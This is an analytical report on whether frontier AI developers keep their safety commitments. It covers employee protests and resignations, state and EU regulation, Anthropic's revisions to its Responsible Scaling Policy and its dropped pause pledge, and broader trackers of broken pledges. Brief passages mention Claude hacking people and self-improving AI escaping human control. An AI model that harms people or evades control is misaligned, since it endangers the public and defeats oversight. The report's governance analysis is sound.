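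In April more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google signed its classified agreement anyway. In 2018 Google had let its Pentagon drone contract expire after around 4,000 employees protested. The smaller number of signatures explains only part of the difference. The drone contract was small, and the Pentagon was not threatening its suppliers at the time. By 2026 G included the risk of being treated like Anthropic. Employees' threat to leave was also weaker, because most other frontier developers had accepted similar terms, which left unhappy researchers few places to go.

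OpenAI's employees did better in March, when criticism from them and from users led the company to revise its Pentagon contract within days. OpenAI could keep the contract by changing some of its wording, so G was low. We should expect employees to win concessions like this much more often than they stop a large contract or a release.

### What speaking up costs an employee

Developers pay researchers partly in shares that vest only after they have worked for a set time, and those who resign give up any unvested shares. An employee with $5 million of Anthropic stock would lose about $800,000 if a delayed release lowered the price by as much as it rose on 30 November 2026. *Amoral Drift* treats researchers' equity as a reason they push for growth, but equity also gives worried researchers a reason to keep quiet.

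Until 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel even vested equity if a departing employee refused to promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, refused to sign even though his equity made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and said it would not take anyone's vested equity.

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". At least in his case, this counters the suspicion that warnings about AI are advertising. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but his warning covered the whole industry and could have lowered their value too.

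Coxon gave up money, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also described what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which colleagues could use to justify pushing ahead.

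### Whether departures change a company

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality, and who would have been its most effective critics, tend to leave first when it declines. Suppose 30 of the 100 people on a safety team would object to a risky release. If half of the objectors resign and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, 15 objectors remain, and executives hear less opposition the next time.

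Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Kokotajlo, who had already left the company, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left. He described a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about those risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what could be published. He was partly guessing at other people's reasons for leaving.

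David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he mainly objected to OpenAI's trial-and-error approach of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. He called for nuclear-level safeguards instead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

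After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson counted himself "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". The company's rapid hiring would make that true even if few people had left. Either way, not many of its staff can compare how it treats risk now with how it did before ChatGPT.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks more safety researchers should leave. His open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), argued that safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best reason to stay. Researchers who leave could join LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design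 and had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Bengio therefore stands to gain as an employer if researchers take his advice, though he had been warning about these risks for years before he founded LawZero.

His case is strongest for researchers whose work mostly makes products more reliable, since a company would pay someone else to do it. It is weaker for the few who can delay a release. At Anthropic, the founders would apparently also need employees' votes to override the trust, so an override could become easier if many critics left.

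Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". His resignation did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, which it did later that month.

The September departures had more effect, probably because the public noticed. Coxon's post received more than 115 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, thought such support from current staff set this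 resignation apart from earlier ones. An executive can disregard criticism from one former employee more easily than from the head of a research team.

On 11 September Joe Benton, the former Anthropic safety researcher, called for independent checks on developers. The next day Amodei proposed embedded outside evaluators. Amodei could hardly have planned this in a day, and OpenAI's researchers had been pressing for a slowdown since the summer, so the resignations may have affected the timing of his proposal more than its content. Benton was about to join METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' models. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) gives as the reason that restraint will lack political support while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. A researcher who moves to an evaluator knows where to look, and may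 be more useful there than as one of many objectors inside a company.

### What customers can see

Customers can reward only the safety they can observe. They notice leaks and outages, but cannot tell whether Anthropic spent one month or two testing a model for biological weapons risks. They may even see good safeguards as a defect, because a filter strict enough to stop a terrorist will also block some legitimate biologists, who notice the refusals but cannot see any attack the filter prevented.

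Suppose customers who supply 2% of Anthropic's revenue would leave if they learned that it had skipped a month of testing. At the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion a year. If the customers have a 10% chance of finding out, the expected loss is $140 million, much less than the $700 million of growth that a month of testing might cost. Testing pays for itself only if the chance of discovery is above about 50%. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could greatly raise that chance.

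Without such evidence, customers have to rely on reputation. A company known for safety can charge more or win cautious customers, and could lose that advantage if caught being careless. It can also protect the advantage by spending more on what outsiders notice, such as long published reports, and less on what they don't. A strong reputation should therefore make Anthropic slower to break a visible promise, but it is much weaker evidence of how Anthropic handles work that outsiders can't check.

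### The November statement against Anthropic

Critics attacked that reputation on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, whose theory *Amoral Drift* builds on, and people who normally disagree about AI, from safety researchers to accelerationists who want it built as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

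The organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Mowshowitz's reading of the stock market filing supports the first charge, and Anthropic does not dispute that it changed its pause policy. Its lobbying record is mixed.

Amodei had answered much the same criticism in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei argued that Anthropic's safety measures over the past year had been commercially costly and far outweighed Calvin's complaints. He cited the company's support for California's safety law, its strict biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute and its refusal to sell to companies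 based in China. He conceded that Anthropic had handled some things badly, including a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked people. He defended staying at the frontier as part of the race to the top.

Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by taking these measures, but thought other considerations had forced it to take several of them. A sacrifice made under pressure is weaker evidence of how the company will behave without that pressure.

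The statement had no visible effect on investors, and Anthropic's shares jumped on their first day. Most buyers had probably already decided, and they may have liked the plan the signers objected to. Customers and recruits would take longer to react. Some signers also had commercial reasons to want Anthropic weakened, among them Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which promotes openly available models, and Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company.

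The signers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race, but singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. Accusations of hypocrisy hurt only companies that have made promises. This makes promises harder to break but also gives the next developer a reason not to make any.

### How a published framework became enforceable

Developers once risked little more than embarrassment if they ignored their own safety frameworks. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar. The EU AI Act goes further by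 requiring developers to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they promise in their frameworks.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure models against theft |
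| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties apply since August 2025; the European Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |

Most leading developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to a written safety framework as a way of showing that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information, restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

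SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safety framework, so the company largely decides which commitments officials can enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. A company that expects such disputes has good reason to word its framework vaguely.

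A company may also write a weaker safety framework to comply with the law and keep its more demanding policy mostly voluntary, though a false statement about that policy could still break the law. Calvin complained that Anthropic had created a separate "frontier compliance framework" for legal purposes, which was weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and had no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 also allows a developer to change its framework, release a model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later.

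The law may help employees more. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing critical risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Someone in Robinson's job could flag a misleading safety report without resigning. Coxon would have had less to report, because he was worried about what Anthropic might do later.

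### How much the fines would hurt

The first figure reported for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, works out to about $183 million a day. At that rate, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million fine is 24 minutes. A fine of three percent of a year's turnover would be roughly $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

Suppose Anthropic could save $700 million by skipping a month of testing that its framework required. California would have to prove about 700 violations to cancel that gain. If the EU based its maximum fine on current revenue, about a one in three chance of that fine would be enough to offset the gain. However, the EU uses revenue from the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is about $680 million, slightly less than the gain.

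Besides leading to fines, a proven violation of these laws would give investors and injured people useful evidence in lawsuits, where damages could be far larger than the fines. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that AI companies were already facing suits over losing control of their models.

### Attempts to override state law

The state laws may not last. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that a safety group considered too weak to deal with advanced AI.

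In September, Senate negotiators proposed a draft bill that would also override state AI laws, but would give developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release for one month could cost Anthropic up to 700 times California's maximum fine. None of these proposals had become law by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected differing state laws to survive the midterm elections but thought a federal standard was possible.

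A developer's position on these bills is some evidence of its motives. A developer that mainly wants one set of rules should accept a federal power to block releases in exchange for an end to state laws, while one that wants fewer rules should support ending state laws but oppose the federal power. As Calvin read it, Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden much of state law and made it very hard for the government to block a model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some respects and weaker in others, and was not convinced that it was better than passing nothing.

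## Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise. The promise was specific, keeping it could have been very expensive, and the board could change it without outside consent. If companies follow their incentives, commitments like this should be among the first they drop. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and we can check some of them against the successive versions of its policy.

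### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which became stricter as models became more dangerous. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) placed its models at ASL-2. It defined ASL-3 for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own, and left higher levels to be defined later. Anthropic committed to stop making its models more capable, hold back new releases, or both, if its ability to make models more capable outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level.

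To know when to pause, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would then be tested again before reaching that level, because its effective compute would have grown only fourfold. If a test gave a warning and the security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training.

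Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It wrote that rivals' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

When Britain asked developers about their safety policies in 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It added that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

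### How versions 2.0 to 2.2 loosened the promise

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made the testing rules more flexible. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it did not think anyone could yet measure such a margin with confidence. It had also found some small breaches of its own rules, including a set of tests finished three days late.

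A footnote added in 2024 mattered more because it made the promise to pause depend partly on rivals, though few people seem to have noticed. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the footnote states that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

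In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the one below. Version 2.2, from 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not much affect the risk. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it, since it put its first ASL-3 safeguards into operation the same month.

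Version 2.2 still committed Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic could not meet the ASL-3 standard or find temporary measures that were just as good, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it. It would also stop training any model of similar or greater capability until the security standard was in place.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The table compares it with the two earlier versions.

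| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
| If rivals are less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the risk and seek regulation | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger safeguards it recommends |
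| Protection against theft by governments | Left for later | Required for the most capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Test results where possible | Summaries of safety reports with each release | A risk report every three to six months, and a safety roadmap |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It only recommends the stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop most government-backed thieves, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

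The safety roadmap is a public list of goals, such as doing ambitious security research and keeping central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems would check for problems. Anthropic will grade its own progress and does not treat the goals as hard commitments. It must explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significantly greater risks than released ones. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals are creating the same danger, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

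A risk report requires outside review only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Version 3.0 defined a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached that level.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

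Version 3.0's only promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it thinks it has lost its lead.

In the second situation, every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its model is safe. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are. The appendix covers a third situation, in which one rival has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay.

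Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its rivals are careful. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that developers take the fewest precautions when a race is close, as this one is, and the appendix leaves Anthropic free to reduce its own precautions.

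The appendix would not help the testers in the earlier example who want another month to check for biological weapons risks, unless the model was also highly capable. Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections in such cases, but it has not promised to hold the model back if those protections fail.

Versions 3.1 to 3.3 did not change these situations. Anthropic (2026) explained that version 3.1, from 2 April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from 8 July, keeps the sentence on pausing, which says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, so the company can consider a pause and decide against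 it without breaking the policy.

Both promises to delay depend on the definition of a highly capable model, which did change. Version 3.1 specified that AI capabilities as a whole must advance twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but overall progress stays steady because something else is slowing it down. A model also qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic said these changes were attempts to define the start of rapid self-improvement, which had proved difficult, but the July change means that Anthropic could automate much of its research before either promise applied.

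### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons on the same day as version 3.0. It thought the old policy had succeeded in some respects. The need to meet ASL-3 had led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and rivals had adopted similar frameworks.

Other parts of the policy had not worked. Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models were available.

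Anthropic also complained that governments had been slow to act and that American politics had turned against regulation. It said that one company might be unable to implement some of the higher-level safeguards alone, citing RAND's judgment that meeting the strictest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

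Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor (2026) also reported. He denied that the change was a U-turn.

Anthropic's complaint about regulation is only partly fair. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. But developers largely decide for themselves what is acceptable, so the code would not force a careless rival to stop.

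Competition alone doesn't explain why Anthropic removed the promise when it did. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". If it did arise, the 2024 footnote would already have allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards. But the footnote applied only once a rival had reached the threshold or was about to, so Anthropic couldn't use it if it got there well ahead of the others. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends, as long as a rival is close behind.

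### The dispute over broken promises

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to play down the risk from its own models. They preferred an honest policy with more reporting, though they noted that Anthropic would still largely assess its own work. They also thought it could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation.

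Mowshowitz agreed that announcing the change was better than quietly breaking the promise, but argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had still broken promises that people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Evan Hubinger had dismissed a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear, and had quoted the commitment from the policy. Such assurances could help Anthropic recruit people who worried about AI and respond to critics of those who joined. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to drop the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but should still answer for having made the promise.

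Hubinger replied that he had only said the text was clear, not that it would never change. He added that the policy had always depended on governments turning such rules into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a large financial interest in the company, but critics including Habryka agreed that his position had been consistent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted the policies to push companies to work on safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and build agreement about the risks, none of which required an unbreakable promise.

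Karnofsky argued that a demanding target works when a company can reach it. To make its models hard to trick into helping with weapons, Anthropic needed cooperation from many departments that had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. But the policy's higher levels seemed to require protection against government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need that protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it that fast without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He thought this had begun to distort how the company assessed risk, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have such serious consequences.

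This is a good argument against the old rule, but it doesn't show that outsiders misread the rule. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic in 2023, and the company's own statement to the British government is better evidence of what it meant than his goals for such policies. Other early supporters also valued the pause. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* said that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause", though it also warned that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

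Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, conceded the most. He said the first version and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement", including his own.

### What the dates rule out

Thomas also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025 and had seen similar drafts for at least three months before it came out. The Pentagon's ultimatum, which Hegseth delivered on the day version 3.0 took effect, therefore cannot explain the new policy. No single release by a rival can explain it either, although competition in general could.

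Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced a $30 billion funding round at a $380 billion valuation on 12 February. The investors committed their money before the public knew of the change to the pause commitment. Some may have heard about the drafts, but there is no public sign that any of them asked for the change. Investors put in even more in May, at a much higher valuation, so breaking the promise did not noticeably hurt Anthropic's ability to raise money.

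On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said it was becoming hard to rule this out for new models. Reaching that threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals to acceptable levels. It would not by itself have forced a pause. Karnofsky was worried about the next thresholds up. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise when a costly pause had become plausible but was not yet required.

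### Three explanations

Competitive pressure, a badly designed rule and a promise that was never credible could each have caused this reversal. The table lists, for each explanation, an observation that would favour it over the other two.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it | Is it in the public record? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Anthropic keeps its promise to delay where rivals are no threat, and drops it elsewhere | Yes, in the appendix on competitors |
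| A badly designed rule | Anthropic fixes the vague thresholds but still promises to pause where the safeguards are clear and achievable | No |
| A promise that was never credible | Documents from 2023 or 2024 show that its leaders did not intend to pause | No |

The evidence for competitive pressure is suggestive but not decisive. The two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay may be so rare that it gave up nothing by making the promise, and a company that never meant to pause could have written the same appendix. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic actually delayed while it was well ahead.

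Poor design explains why Anthropic rewrote its thresholds, but it doesn't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Anthropic did have trouble with the biology tests, and it had been reporting problems with its methods since 2024. But the ASL-3 standard was fairly clear, and Anthropic had shown that it could meet it at reasonable cost. If design were the whole problem, we would expect Anthropic to keep the promise to pause at that level, but it dropped the pause there too while keeping the safeguards.

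On the third explanation, there is no public evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately intended in 2023, or of whether they ever set money aside for a pause. Thomas had long considered a unilateral pause fairly unlikely, but Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force one, so at least one senior employee took them seriously. Anthropic also put a lot of effort into meeting ASL-3, which it would have had less reason to do if it regarded the whole policy as empty.

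The explanations fit together if we ask what it would cost to keep the promise at each level. Let K be the cost of keeping it and B the cost of openly breaking it, mainly in lost trust. A company that weighs only these costs keeps the promise while

K < B.

At ASL-3, K was some engineering work and some annoyed customers. At the next level, K could have been years without a new model while rivals took Anthropic's business. B grew much less, if at all, so the promise could be credible in 2025 but not in 2027. Competition raised K, as did a rule requiring safeguards that nobody could build in time. An analyst who compared K and B in 2023 could have predicted that Anthropic would rewrite the policy before it had to pause for long, but not the month in which it would do so.

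The new policy may soon be tested, since Anthropic has warned investors that it could be close to the threshold for a highly capable model. If the company goes ahead mainly because rivals would anyway, its next risk report must describe what it knows about their safeguards and how that affected the decision. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever makes a long and costly pause.

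## The wider record of kept and broken commitments

Anthropic's pause commitment was one promise by one company, so we cannot use it to judge how often developers keep their promises. Researchers and watchdogs have tried to measure this by checking many promises, mostly against the companies' own publications.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

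The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to catch insiders who might steal a model. A company earned a point if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

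The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They averaged 17%, and eleven scored zero. They also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%. By contrast, all sixteen had described what their models could do, which is similar to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing safety information with the government.

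The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on protecting its model weights, even though it has a good reason for secrecy, since describing its defences in detail could help a thief. The low score for reporting flaws is harder to excuse, because companies usually encourage such reports by offering rewards, which work only if people know about them.

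Elsewhere the scoring was generous. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, but half the companies had no models that generate audio or images. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also could not separate what companies did because of the commitments from what they would have done anyway. The 53% could therefore be higher or lower than the share of promises the companies kept.

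### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised safety frameworks by February 2025. AGORA's archive entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists three outcomes the companies were to achieve, on risk management, accountability and transparency. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

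The Midas Project graded the frameworks when the deadline arrived. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, among others, with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. The grades were one watchdog's opinion of the written policies, with some evidence on whether companies had followed them.

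The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the French developer Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had still not published a framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Both had signed the commitments at Seoul, Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu. This is probably the clearest broken promise in the record, since anyone could check it and keeping it required only publishing a document. It has received far less attention than changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

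### What the ratings measure

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that scores how well developers manage risk, produced a similar ranking in July 2025, with Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%.

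These ratings are a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade although it had promised very little, and Anthropic came first a few months after withdrawing its best-known commitment. A company can improve its grade by promising more, and can keep a fairly good grade after breaking part of the promise.

The experts relied mainly on public documents and could not verify what companies told them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several of the experts are prominent advocates of action against catastrophic risk. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low grade, but not the missing framework.

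The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. One expert thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

Another way to find reversals is to record every edit to a company's policy pages. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial tracker, does this for OpenAI and other companies. One edit it recorded in September 2026 removed a loading indicator and reformatted a page title. Trackers like this are good at catching quiet rewrites of a promise, but they miss a company that ignores a promise without changing its wording.

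### The main reversals

The table lists the best-documented reversals and one alleged breach. The pressures in the last column were present at the time, but they did not necessarily cause the change.

| Date | Promise | What changed | Company's stated reason | Pressure present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI would spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 on aligning superhuman AI | It dissolved the team, which former staff said had never received close to that amount | None for the shortfall; it said other teams would continue the work | Other teams wanted the same chips |
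| February 2025 | Google would pause, or find other measures, if a model neared a threshold before safeguards were ready | It said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on other developers | One company's safeguards do little for society unless others have them too | Competition |
| March 2025 | Google would publish safety reports for major new models | The public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before a short report appeared | The release was experimental | Strong new models from rivals |
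| April 2025 | OpenAI would apply its safeguards whatever rivals did | It allowed itself to adjust them if a rival released a risky model | The risks might have changed | Competition; reports of shorter safety testing |
| April 2025 | OpenAI would assess models' powers of persuasion under its framework | It moved persuasion to other policies | Usage rules and investigations of misuse would cover it | The same |
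| May 2025 | xAI would publish a final framework by 10 May | It published one on 20 August | None | xAI was trying to catch up, and released Grok 4 in July |
| February 2026 | Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind | It kept only two narrow promises to delay | Rivals would continue, and some thresholds had proved unworkable | Competition |
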